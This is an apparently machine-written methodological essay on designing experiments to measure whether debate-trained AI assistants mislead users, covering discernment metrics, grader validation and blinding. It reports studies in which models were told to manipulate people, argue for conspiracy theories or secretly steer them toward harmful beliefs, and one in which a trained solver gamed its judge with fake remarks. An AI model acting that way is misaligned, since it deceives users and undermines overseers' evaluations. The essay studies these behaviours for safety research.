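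*Just the Facts* also tested the wording of the statement that participants rated. An AI had written each statement from the participant's own account, often including the evidence they mentioned, so a lower rating might mean only that they had given up one piece of evidence. When the statement left the evidence out, belief fell by 13.3 points, which was not detectably different from the fall with the standard version. Fixed factual claims avoid this problem, as long as each one makes a single point.

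Researchers may want to know whether people who trust AI are easier to mislead. Questions about traits like this are also best asked in an earlier survey. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (2023) explains that asking about a trait just before the treatment can influence later answers, while asking afterwards risks recording a trait that the treatment has already changed. *Just the Facts* had the second problem when it used older data in which open-mindedness was measured about 12 days after the chats. More open-minded people had changed their beliefs more, but changing their minds may have led people to see themselves as more open-minded.

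### Asking again later

An immediate rating can't show whether an effect lasts. In earlier work, Hackenburg and colleagues found that around 40% of the effect remained after a month. That may be a fair guide to the first few weeks but not to the rest of the year. In their study with elite debaters, they invited all participants back in September 2026, typically 10 months after the first two experiments and about 5 months after the others. AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Participants in the donation experiment received a new bonus to share with the charity, and the original effect on giving was no longer detectable.

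A one-month follow-up is sensible for tests of debate training. If the training adds 3 points immediately and 40% of that lasts, researchers will have to detect a 1.2-point difference among fewer people, so the follow-up should be a secondary outcome. Researchers would also have to wait a month to correct any false beliefs. They can limit this delay to harmless claims, or use the follow-up only for opinions and correct answers.

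### From intentions to signatures

Behavioural measures range from stating an intention, which demands the least of participants, to giving up something of value. For example, Akbulut and colleagues asked people who had discussed an investment or a food supplement whether they would like to consult a professional adviser about it, and they could say yes without giving anything up.

Participants also had to decide what to do with a bonus. After choosing an investment strategy, they could keep a bonus of about £1 or stake some of it on that strategy, supposedly with a chance of doubling or halving it. In the health experiment, they could give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. Neither the investment nor the supplement was real, but participants didn't know that when they decided.

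The behaviour that demanded more of people was not always harder to change. In the investment experiment, talking to the AI made people more likely to stake money than reading information cards did, but there was no detectable difference in requests for an adviser. In the health experiment, beliefs changed, but neither kind of behaviour changed detectably. A request for an adviser is also ambiguous, since it can show either commitment to a plan or doubt about it.

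Researchers can measure behaviour directly by letting participants donate real money. Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years. In the June 2026 version of the study, the AI increased donations by 17.2 pence and the canvassers by 6.4 pence, compared with a chat about something else. In an updated version, the increases are 21.3 and 6.6 pence. The AI raised both the share of people who gave and the average gift among those who did. However, the stakes were small, and the money was a bonus that participants had only just received.

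One way to measure behaviour is to record whether people sign a real petition, which is free but gives their name and email address to a campaign. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used this measure in two experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK, some of whom took part more than once. Each participant talked to a model for about seven minutes on average. The model's instructions were to persuade them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as voting reform, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs, without revealing that aim. A control group instead chatted about a neutral topic such as recycling. People counted as having signed only if they entered their details, agreed to receive emails from the organisation and submitted the form.

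In the first experiment, the persuasive chats raised the share of participants who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points. Participants also donated 8 pence more to the organisation behind the petition. When they could redirect money raised for the organisation to another charity, they were 11.3 points more likely to let the organisation keep it. They clicked slightly more often in a dull task that earned money for the organisation, but that result depended on a single petition, about child poverty. The second experiment used new persuasion strategies and raised the share who signed by 19.7 points.

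### Attitudes and actions can diverge

Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second.

These correlations are based on very few data points. A standard approximation gives 95% intervals of about −0.47 to 0.55 for the first and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second, so even a fairly strong relationship remains possible. Chance errors in each condition's estimate also bring the correlations closer to zero. And the correlations compare conditions, not people, so they don't show that the participants who signed were different from those who changed their minds.

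The comparison of prompts is better evidence. In the first experiment, telling the model to supply facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but the effects on signing were almost the same. In the second, the same approach was among the best at changing attitudes but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies raised signing the most, by 23.7 points. The amount people said they had learned rose with the effects on attitudes but not with the effects on signing.

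Part of the explanation may be that attitudes and behaviour change in different people. In an exploratory analysis, attitudes changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters, who needed a prompt to act more than an argument.

A study of debate training should measure changes in both belief and behaviour. If the training teaches an assistant to cite more evidence, it might change users' beliefs a lot but their actions very little. If it teaches the assistant to pressure users, they might act on a view they already held, which belief ratings would not show.

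However, the petition results don't fully apply to ordinary help. The models in that study were promoting an action and could ask people directly to take it. An assistant with no such goal will more often influence what people do by changing what they think is true. Someone who wrongly believes that a phone contract has free roaming will probably choose it without being urged to. For practical advice, belief and behaviour may therefore be more closely connected than they were for petitions.

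### Actions suited to an assistant

Following advice is the most direct behavioural outcome. Participants can make a provisional choice, talk to the assistant and then choose again with a bonus at stake. When the answer is a number, a common measure is

weight given to advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

If a user first estimates a contract's monthly cost at £30, the assistant says £20 and the user settles on £24, the weight the user gave the advice is (24 − 30) / (20 − 30) = 0.6. The measure is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate, and a high weight is good for the user only if the advice was sound.

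*Tailored to you* includes a more direct test. The researchers asked participants to suggest unusual uses for a household object, and led them to believe that their bonus depended partly on how plausible their suggestions were. The AI offered some impossible uses, and the researchers counted how many of those the participants accepted. A debate study could use the same method to test whether participants will follow plainly bad advice.

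Measuring the effects of advice about daily life requires a longer record. In *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025), a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot, participants logged their meals every day, and the researchers compared the first week with the last. Daily logging is better than asking people afterwards whether they followed the advice, but participants still had to enter the meals themselves, and the chatbot temporarily lost access to the logs.

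Researchers can also measure whether users check a source. The chat window could offer links to documents that confirm or contradict the assistant's claims and record which ones people open. Checking takes time, so users give something up to do it. This measure works only with real topics. Akbulut and colleagues had to stop participants in their policy experiment from leaving the browser window, because a quick search would have shown that the charities were invented. Opening a link doesn't prove that someone read the page, and a user may leave a link unopened because the assistant explained the point well.

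A user's willingness to pay for a second opinion can show how sure they are. Suppose a participant earns £1 for choosing the best contract and can first pay 20 pence for the answer of an expert who is always right. If they think their own choice has a probability *c* of being right, they can expect 100*c* pence without the expert and 80 pence with the expert. Someone who cares only about the expected payment should therefore buy the answer if *c* is below 0.8. If debate training makes users with the wrong contract less willing to buy, it has made their mistakes harder to correct, whereas users with the right contract would only save money by not buying.

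Of the four measures, returning to the assistant is the weakest evidence of persuasion, because people might come back for trust, convenience or pleasant conversation. To measure it, researchers could let participants choose between the assistant and a search engine for a new question at a later session. Participants also have to choose freely, without a reward for returning. In *Tailored to you*, people received a bonus for completing all five days, so their attendance couldn't show whether they wanted to come back.

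### The primary outcome

The primary outcome should be each participant's 0–100 rating of a factual claim immediately after an uninstructed chat, scored so that a higher number is closer to the truth and adjusted for their rating before the chat. Every participant can give this rating, including those who would never sign a petition or buy a second opinion, and it can detect small changes in belief.

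Actions affect people's lives, but most are hard to interpret, even when they take money or effort. A larger donation, another visit or a request for an adviser could each be good or bad for the user. A yes-or-no action also gives less information about each person than a rating does.

The main secondary outcome should be users' choice between products such as phone contracts, with a bonus for picking the best one. Researchers should commit to this outcome before the study and report it whatever the belief ratings show. If the ratings stay the same but more users choose the wrong contract, researchers shouldn't conclude that debate training had no effect.

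## How can a study tell misleading from well-argued help?

A more persuasive assistant helps users when it is right and misleads them when it is wrong, so users' average accuracy can improve even as they accept more of its wrong answers. Researchers therefore need to compare the models separately on right and wrong answers, then read the conversations to see how the assistant changed users' minds.

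### Crossing the model with correctness

The study varies which model a participant talks to and whether the model's answer is correct. It needs questions with verified answers, such as which phone contract is cheapest for a given customer, and the models must get some of them wrong. After each chat, participants say whether they accept the assistant's answer. This gives four acceptance rates, one for correct answers and one for wrong answers from each of the two models.

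*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) describes an early experiment of this kind, in which 1,192 people rated true and false news headlines before and after seeing GPT-3's judgment. GPT-3's deceptive explanations were more convincing than its honest ones. Some participants saw only a verdict of "true" or "false". A debate study could likewise show a small group only each model's final answer. If two models give the same answer, and users who read the full replies accept it more often from one model but users who see only the answer don't, the argument must be causing the difference.

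A standard measure of discernment, or how well users accept correct answers and reject wrong ones, is

*d*′ = z(share of correct answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted).

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. If users accept wrong answers as often as correct ones, *d*′ is 0.

Suppose users accept 80% of the control model's correct answers and 45% of its wrong ones, compared with 85% and 60% for the debate-trained model.

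| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched control | 80% | 45% | 0.842 − (−0.126) ≈ 0.97 |
| Debate-trained model | 85% | 60% | 1.036 − 0.253 ≈ 0.78 |

The debate-trained model is more persuasive in both columns, but its users are worse at telling its good answers from its bad ones. In the example, their *d*′ falls by 0.18. *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment* reports a slightly smaller difference between people who received specific tips on spotting fakes (median *d*′ of 0.40) and people who received none (0.25).

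The measure comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed to study the senses. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* uses it to separate two reasons why people believe false information: they may be unable to tell it from the truth, or they may be too ready to believe anything. A second quantity, the criterion, captures that readiness:

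*c* = −½ [z(share of correct answers accepted) + z(share of wrong answers accepted)].

A lower *c* means that users accept answers more readily. In the example, *c* falls from −0.36 to −0.64, so debate training has made users more trusting as well as less discerning.

More trust can still leave users better off if the assistant is usually right. In the example, users' acceptance rate rises by 5 percentage points for correct answers and 15 for wrong ones. They make more correct judgments overall if the assistant is right more than 75% of the time, and fewer if it is right less often.

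Real advice-taking has a similar pattern. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it disagreed with people, they switched to its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. Berger and colleagues conclude that people discriminate poorly between good and bad advice and follow AI advice too little. A more persuasive assistant might therefore have improved those decisions without making people better at telling good advice from bad.

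Users' overall accuracy measures whether the model helps them on balance at its current error rate. Discernment measures how well they can protect themselves when the model is wrong, which matters most when a single mistake would do serious harm.

### Calculating discernment with few answers

A participant who accepts every correct answer has a rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common remedy, which adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of answers. Someone who accepts all five correct answers then gets a rate of 5.5/6, or about 92%.

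A score for each person is coarse when they see only a few wrong answers. Participants in *Investigation of relation between cyber hygiene and news veracity judgements* judged only two false news items, so each person's score on those items could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

It is better to analyse all the judgments together, with a probit regression:

probability of acceptance = Φ(β₀ + β₁C + β₂D + β₃CD).

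Φ reverses z, turning a position on the normal curve back into a share. C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and D is 1 for the debate-trained model and 0 for the control. β₁ is the control model's *d*′, and β₃ is the change in *d*′ with debate training, which is −0.18 in the example. Researchers can add terms for differences between participants and between questions.

### Comparable mistakes

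Random assignment makes the two groups of participants comparable, but not the models' mistakes. Suppose the control model gets 30 questions wrong, and users accept 30% of its 15 obvious mistakes and 60% of its 15 subtle ones, or 45% overall. If debate training corrects all the obvious mistakes and leaves the subtle ones unchanged, acceptance of wrong answers rises to 60%. That is the same rise as in the worked example, although no wrong answer has become more convincing.

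Researchers can solve this problem by comparing how often users accept each model's answers only on mistakes that both models share, as Wen and colleagues did, and by also reporting users' accuracy on all the questions.

If there are too few shared mistakes, researchers can create some, for example by giving both models the same outdated price list so that both mistakenly recommend the wrong contract. If one model detects that the list is out of date, the study should count that as a benefit. Alternatively, researchers can write the opening sentence of each reply, including the wrong answer, and let the model continue. This guarantees the same answer, but a model may defend an answer written for it differently from a mistake of its own.

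### Persuading people of right and wrong answers

Randomly assigning which answer the assistant argues for also makes mistakes comparable, though it tests persuasion the assistant was told to attempt. Liu, Salvi and colleagues did this with a ten-question quiz in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025). The 888 quiz takers chose between two answers to each question and earned money for correct ones. Some worked alone, and the rest chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

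| Persuader | Followed towards the right answer | Followed towards the wrong answer | Approximate *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% | 1.32 |
| Paid human | 85.1% | 35.4% | 1.42 |

Claude was more persuasive whether it argued for the right or the wrong answer, and its advantage was bigger for the wrong answer. The *d*′ values are rough calculations from the group averages. The study's separate accuracy figures give values of 1.06 and 1.09, so any difference in discernment was probably small.

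The baseline is the group that worked alone, which answered 70.2% of questions correctly. Accuracy was 12.2 points higher (82.4%) when Claude argued for the right answer and 15.1 points lower (55.1%) when it argued for the wrong one. With effects of that size, an assistant would need to be right more than about 55% of the time for its users to answer more accurately than they would alone.

Quiz takers' compliance with Claude's wrong answers also fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while their compliance with its right answers showed no clear decline. Compliance with human persuaders did not decline for either right or wrong answers. A debate study that shows participants many wrong answers could teach them to distrust the assistant in a way that ordinary use would not. Each participant should therefore discuss only a few questions, in random order, and researchers should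 check whether the first question gives the same result as the later ones.

The experiments by Costello and colleagues on conspiracy theories also compare persuasion towards and away from the truth. Automated fact-checking classed 91% of the theories as false. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against one. The standard version raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. On average, arguing for the truth was not clearly more persuasive, but very large changes of mind were more often towards the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

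Telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut the average rise in belief to 4.6 points and left the fall at 11.0. The rise shrank partly because the model refused to argue for the theory in about 15% of the chats where it had been told to. When it did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the standard version's effect, even though few of its claims were false.

### Checking claims and omissions

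Researchers can check an assistant's claims as Costello and colleagues did. They used one model to split each reply into separate claims, keep those specific enough to verify, and label each as supporting or opposing the theory. Another model with web access then scored each claim from 0 (false) to 100 (true), and they counted claims scoring below 40 as false. A debate study should report the number of false claims as well as their share. If one model makes an average of 20 claims, 10% of them false, and another makes an average of 10, 15% of them false, the first has a lower share of false claims but gives the user more of them.

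Counting false claims is a poor way to measure how misleading a conversation is. When the standard GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 11.5 points, close to the overall average. In a later experiment, 40.7% of Claude Opus 4.6's claims for the theories were false, compared with 88.6% of Gemini 3 Pro's, yet Claude raised belief by 23.2 points and Gemini by 16.1. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that accuracy made Claude more persuasive. But a study that only counted false claims would have wrongly ranked Gemini as the more misleading model.

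To measure misleading omissions, experts can list the important facts for and against each answer before anyone sees the conversations. For the phone contracts, a low monthly fee would be a fact in favour and roaming charges a fact against. Graders then mark which facts the assistant mentioned. If it mentions 80% of the facts that favour its answer and 30% of those against it, the slant is 50 percentage points.

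Some slant is reasonable, because a good answer doesn't give every weak objection equal space. A better measure than slant is how often the assistant leaves out a fact that would have led most people to reject its answer. Researchers can identify such facts in a pilot by showing people the same answer with and without each one.

### Checking confidence and manipulation

Researchers can measure unwarranted confidence by comparing how sure replies sound with how often they are right. Graders who see only the wording rate how confident the assistant seems, from 0 to 100. If replies that sound 90% certain are right only 75% of the time, the assistant is overconfident by 15 percentage points. If a model sounds more confident after training and its accuracy has risen to match, the added confidence is warranted.

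Confident wording may help persuade people. In the quiz experiment, Claude used more words such as "completely" and "totally" than the human persuaders did. Using these words more often was associated with higher compliance and statistically accounted for about 1.5 points of Claude's advantage. However, DeepSeek v3 used them even more often in a follow-up and was less persuasive overall. Liu, Salvi and colleagues caution that such words may only be a proxy for other features of the text.

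Manipulative cues are harder to define. Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- othering and maligning, which attributes bad qualities to another group
- making people doubt those around them, including institutions such as the media
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

When graders apply the cue about doubting other sources, they should record whether the doubt was justified. Debate training gives a model practice in criticism, so the model may question sources more often, and sometimes it will be right to. Without this record, graders could count a correct warning about an unreliable website as manipulation.

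### Do manipulative cues predict success?

Akbulut and colleagues ran experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. Participants either read one-sided information cards or talked to Gemini 3 Pro. In one AI group, the model had a hidden goal and instructions not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. In the other, it had instructions to use manipulative cues to pursue that goal.

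The percentages below come from the study's counts. "Strengthened" covers people who began neutral or on the promoted side and moved at least halfway to the end of the scale. "Changed sides" covers people who began on the opposite side.

| Subject and outcome | Cards | AI with a goal only | AI told to use cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy: strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Public policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
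| Finance: strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health: strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Akbulut and colleagues describe the AI as most effective in finance and least effective in health, relative to the cards. But in both AI groups, more people's views strengthened in health than in finance, as a share of participants. The cards were also much more persuasive in health, which left the AI less room to outdo them. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may have found the health cards convincing because they looked like reviews from a focus group.

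On public policy, the instructions raised the share of replies with manipulative cues from 8.8% to 30.3% but had no detectable effect on beliefs. They had detectable effects on both of the health outcomes and on the strengthening of views in finance, but the automated grader that counted the cues didn't assess those conversations, so the study can't show whether the cues caused these effects.

People were less likely to move towards the model's goal in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources. These are correlations, not corrected for the number of cues tested. The model may have appealed to fear or guilt when someone was already resisting, which would make those appeals look ineffective even if they helped. A rise in cues after debate training would therefore not show that users were misled.

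### Validating automated graders

Thousands of conversations are too many for people to read closely, so a model has to do most of the grading. Researchers need to know both how often it misses a problem and how often it flags one that isn't there, because a single accuracy figure doesn't separate these errors.

Akbulut and colleagues' grader was 94.8% accurate on clear examples labelled by experts. On a harder set of replies, which an earlier version of the grader had flagged, it agreed with ordinary human raters only 57.3% of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, experts' agreement was 0.15 with the grader and −0.046 with those raters. The grader was therefore reliable on obvious manipulation, but people barely agreed with each other on the difficult cases.

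Even a low rate of false alarms matters when real cues are rare. In simulated chats where the model only had to help the user make a decision, the grader flagged 1.9% of replies, and many of those flags could have been mistakes. Simulated users also can't replace real ones here. When the model had instructions to use cues, the grader flagged 64.5% of its replies to simulated users, about twice the rate with real participants.

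The greater danger is a grader that makes different errors for the two models. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five models to check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. They varied how thoroughly the assistant claimed to have checked its work but kept the recommendations and reviews the same. The graders caught almost every bad recommendation throughout. But as the claims became more detailed, the share of good recommendations that the most susceptible grader wrongly rejected rose from 58% to 96%. The rates for the two Claude models barely changed. If debate training makes an assistant explain itself in more detail, a susceptible grader could mistake the detail for a fault.

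Suppose 2% of replies from each model really contain a manipulative cue, and the grader catches 94% of them. If it also flags 2% of the control's clean replies and 5% of the debate-trained model's, it will report rates of 3.8% and 6.8%, although the models are equally manipulative. When researchers know the error rates for each model, they can correct for them:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

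To estimate those error rates, people should label a random sample of replies from each model, including replies the grader did not flag. The sample should cover every subject in the study, because a grader that is accurate on politics may be inaccurate on phone contracts.

Agreement among several automated graders doesn't remove the need for human labels. Costello and colleagues had five models rate participants' social media posts, and the models agreed very closely, at 0.91 on the same kind of scale. Their combined verdict on whether a post was for or against the theory matched a human coder's in 87% of cases. But about 66% agreement was expected by chance, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.62. Kappa equals (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the chance agreement.

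### Combining conversations and outcomes

Participants' opinions of the assistant are not enough to tell whether it misled them. In the first conspiracy experiment, they rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5 when it promoted a theory and 3.84 when it argued against one, and considered it about equally unbiased in both cases. But across all four experiments, among conversations in which the assistant followed its instructions, ratings were somewhat higher when it argued against the theory.

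A study can't rely on transcripts alone either, because a false claim may have no effect on a reader who already knows better, while an accurate but selective answer may mislead many people. A study that measures only outcomes can identify who was misled but not how, and it misses an assistant that uses guilt to push people towards correct answers.

The combination of results can help a developer decide what to do next. If discernment falls and false claims increase, the developer can work on accuracy. If discernment falls but the claims remain accurate, the cause is more likely to be omissions or overconfidence. An increase in manipulative cues deserves a response even if discernment hasn't changed, because attempted manipulation is harmful even when it fails.

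A follow-up experiment can test a suspected cause. Researchers could take replies in which the debate-trained model defended a wrong answer, restore the decisive fact it left out, such as roaming charges, and randomly assign new participants to read either the original or the edited version. If 60% accept the wrong answer after reading the original and 45% accept it after reading the version that includes the roaming charges, the omission accounts for 15 percentage points of acceptance.

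## How can participants, graders and analysts be kept unaware of the training?

Researchers can tell all participants that the assistant is an AI without biasing the comparison, but they shouldn't reveal that some versions have had debate training until they have taken the last measurement. They also shouldn't warn participants that the assistant may try to persuade them, unless the warning is part of the experiment.

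### Saying that the assistant is an AI

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 adults in the UK discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 when the chatbot had no label and by 13.1 points when a prominent label identified it as an AI. The label added almost no information, since at least 98% of each group said afterwards that they had talked to an AI. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports a similar result for written policy messages in an experiment with 1,601 Americans.

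Presenting the AI as a person may matter more, but the evidence conflicts. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), the same model reduced unfounded beliefs about equally whether it was introduced as an AI or as an "expert". *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found that confidence in Covid conspiracy theories fell by about 7 points when people thought they were talking to an AI and 13 when they thought it was a human. Researchers studying assistants have no reason to pretend the AI is a person, and they can give both groups the same true description of it.

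### Warning people about persuasion

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also had a third group, who saw both the AI label and the chatbot's instructions to change their opinion. Their support rose by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups.

In a study of debate training, telling participants that the assistant will try to persuade them would be false if its prompt only asks it to help. The warning would also make the difference between the models harder to detect. Suppose the debate-trained model shifts participants' views by 6 points and its matched control shifts them by 4. If a warning halves both effects, the difference shrinks from 2 points to 1. The warning might also reduce the two effects unequally, because people watching for persuasion may discount the more argumentative model more heavily.

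Warnings can change the conversation too. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held. Some first read that the model was biased against their political party. The strongest version of this warning made the model 28% less effective at correcting the misconception, so a warning can weaken accurate help. That version also led people to write and argue more. A user who argues back is something like the opponent a debate-trained model faced in training, so a warning could turn a test of ordinary chat into a test of debating.

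### General warnings and live disclosure

A general warning comes before the chat and doesn't depend on what the assistant then writes. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested such a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants read that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models "may present information in a biased or selective way". They then discussed a political topic with a model instructed to change their view. The warning cut the change in their attitudes by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). Also telling some participants which side the model would argue for made no detectable difference. By contrast, *Just the Facts* found no clear change when participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, though that comparison could detect only large differences.

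Live disclosure points out manipulation as it happens. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask for advice from a model that secretly steered them towards a harmful belief. For about half of them, an interface called DISARM interrupted after the model's third reply with a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative and named the kind of pressure in that reply. From then on, it tagged each manipulative reply. Participants could click to see the manipulative phrase, an explanation of the tactic and the hidden incentive behind it. A summary counted the tactics used so far.

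Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the model's goal without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78%. Smith and colleagues tested all the features together, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the initial notice alone would have been enough. The tags were also based on unusually good information, the model's own plan for each reply. The reduction was larger than the 48% from the general warning, but the two studies used different models, topics and instructions.

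Unlike a general warning, which is the same for everyone, live disclosure tags depend on the model's replies. If the debate-trained model triggered more tags than the control, its users would get more protection, and the experiment would measure the combined effect of the model and the tags. The first study should therefore leave the tags out. If a developer plans to warn users in the real product, researchers can randomly give the warning to half the users of each model and measure how much it changes the effect of debate training.

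### Keeping the debate training secret

Telling participants that some versions of the assistant practised winning debates would probably put them on guard, and it would give them something to look for. Someone who noticed a lot of quotations might decide they had the debate-trained version and resist it. The result would then mix the effect of the training with the effect of knowing about it.

Before the study, participants could read: "You will talk to an AI assistant. We are comparing several versions and will explain how they differ at the end." This statement is true and makes clear that the researchers are withholding something. Whether they may do so is a separate ethical question.

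### Assigning and presenting the models

The server that runs the chat should randomly assign each participant to a model after they have passed the attention checks and given a first rating, so that the assignment doesn't have to be sent to the survey page. Each conversation should get its own random code, because with a shared label such as "Model A", anyone who recognised the model in one conversation could identify all the others from that model.

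The chat window should look the same for both models, with the same name, greeting and text formatting. The page address and error messages shouldn't reveal which model is in use. Both models' prompts can include the same answer for anyone who asks the assistant what it is, such as "I'm the assistant for this study."

Replies from both models should also take the same time to arrive. Even on identical hardware, a model that writes longer replies takes longer to finish them. The page can show a waiting signal and release every reply after a fixed delay, long enough for either model to finish nearly all its replies. Researchers shouldn't make the replies equally long in the main comparison, because length may be part of how debate training affects users.

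The people who trained the models shouldn't recruit participants, answer their messages, grade conversations or analyse results. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* notes that up to 11 groups of people in a trial may need separate consideration, and that researchers in one survey gave 15 different meanings to "double-blind". Saying who didn't know what, and for how long, is clearer than using that term.

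| Who | What they can know | What they must not know | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | The assistant is an AI and the study compares versions | That the study concerns debate training, and which version they have | They have given their last answer |
| Support staff | The tasks and payment rules | Which model any participant has | Data collection ends |
| Graders | The grading rules | That the study concerns debate training, which model wrote a reply, and how the user's beliefs changed | All grades are final |
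| Analysts | The research question and the results for two coded groups | Which group had the debate-trained model | The planned analyses are finished |
| Keeper of the codes | Which model each participant had | The grades and results | The planned analyses are finished |

### Grading and analysing without the codes

Graders should receive conversations from all the models mixed together in random order, without dates, codes or the participants' ratings. If they graded one model's conversations first, a gradual change in their standards could look like a difference between the models.

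Judgments about manipulation are subjective enough for graders' expectations to influence them. In DISARM, two of the researchers independently labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, with kappa between 0.35 and 0.49. An automated classifier barely agreed with them beyond chance, with kappa between 0.01 and 0.11. A grader who thinks a reply came from the debate-trained model could easily label it manipulative when the case is doubtful.

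Comparing conversations in pairs may be easier than scoring each one alone. DiGiuseppe and Robison used a language model to judge which of two transcripts showed a more argumentative participant. They randomly paired each of 2,010 transcripts with 30 others, so each appeared in about 60 comparisons, and used the results to score each transcript. A debate study could use the same method to judge which of two assistants puts more pressure on the user. The model's prompt shouldn't mention debate training.

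Researchers should settle the analysis plan before anyone learns which group each code stands for. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies a widely used guideline for reporting trials, recommends defining each outcome in detail, including what is measured, the value used for each person, how each group's values are summarised and the time point. It also warns that published outcomes often differ from the registered ones, frequently in ways that favour statistically significant results.

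Analysts can write and test their code on data with shuffled group labels, then run it on the real data with the groups called K and R. At that stage, they may learn that K's users ended up 2 points further from the truth, but not whether K is the debate-trained model. *Study Protocol- Lumbar Epidural Steroid Injections for Spinal Stenosis (LESS)* describes a trial of spinal injections in which the group codes stay hidden until the team has finished every planned analysis.

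Analysts could still guess from the transcripts which assistant had debate training, for example if they see that K quotes twice as much as R. The people who analyse the belief ratings therefore shouldn't have the transcripts until they have finished.

### When style gives the model away

A debate-trained model may have a recognisable style that reveals its training. *Methods of Blinding in Reports of Randomized Controlled Trials Assessing Pharmacologic Treatments* mentions a similar problem in a trial of zinc for colds, where blinding failed because zinc has a distinctive taste. The model might quote heavily, as the debaters trained by Arnesen and colleagues did, or refer to an "opponent" who doesn't exist. The control could be recognisable too, since the solver that Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic learned to insert fake remarks from a judge.

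Participants may notice these habits without knowing what they mean. Similarly, *Recommendations for Designing, Conducting, and Reporting Feeding Trials in Nutrition Research* notes that people can often tell what they are eating, but that hiding the purpose of the trial may still limit the effect of their expectations. Keeping the debate training secret is therefore more important than making the two assistants sound alike.

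### Asking people to guess

After the final rating, researchers should first ask participants what they think the study was testing. If almost nobody mentions training or debate, participants probably stayed unaware of the training. Transcripts can't replace this question, because people often don't voice their suspicions. Even with DISARM's warnings on the screen, participants confronted the model about its motives in only 4.6% of their messages.

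Researchers can then explain that one version practised winning debates, and ask participants which version they had, how sure they are and why. Because this question reveals the training, most participants should get it only after any later follow-up. They may have forgotten the chat by then, so a random subgroup could guess straight after the first session and skip the follow-up. *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching*, a study of a fertility procedure, similarly assigned women at random to guess early or late.

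A common way to score the guesses is Bang's index, calculated separately for each group:

*B* = (right guesses − wrong guesses) / everyone in the group.

People who answer "don't know" count only in the denominator. In the fertility study, 89 of the 139 women who had the procedure guessed right and 18 guessed wrong, so *B* was (89 − 18)/139 ≈ 0.51. In the placebo group, 72 guessed right and 40 guessed wrong, so *B* was about 0.23.

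Analysts have to read the two groups' scores together. If 60% of both groups guess "debate-trained" and the rest guess "control", *B* is 0.2 for the debate-trained group and −0.2 for the control group. The average is zero because both groups were equally likely to guess "debate-trained". If the control group instead splits evenly, its *B* is 0 and the average is 0.1, which means users of the debate-trained model were 10 percentage points more likely than control users to guess "debate-trained".

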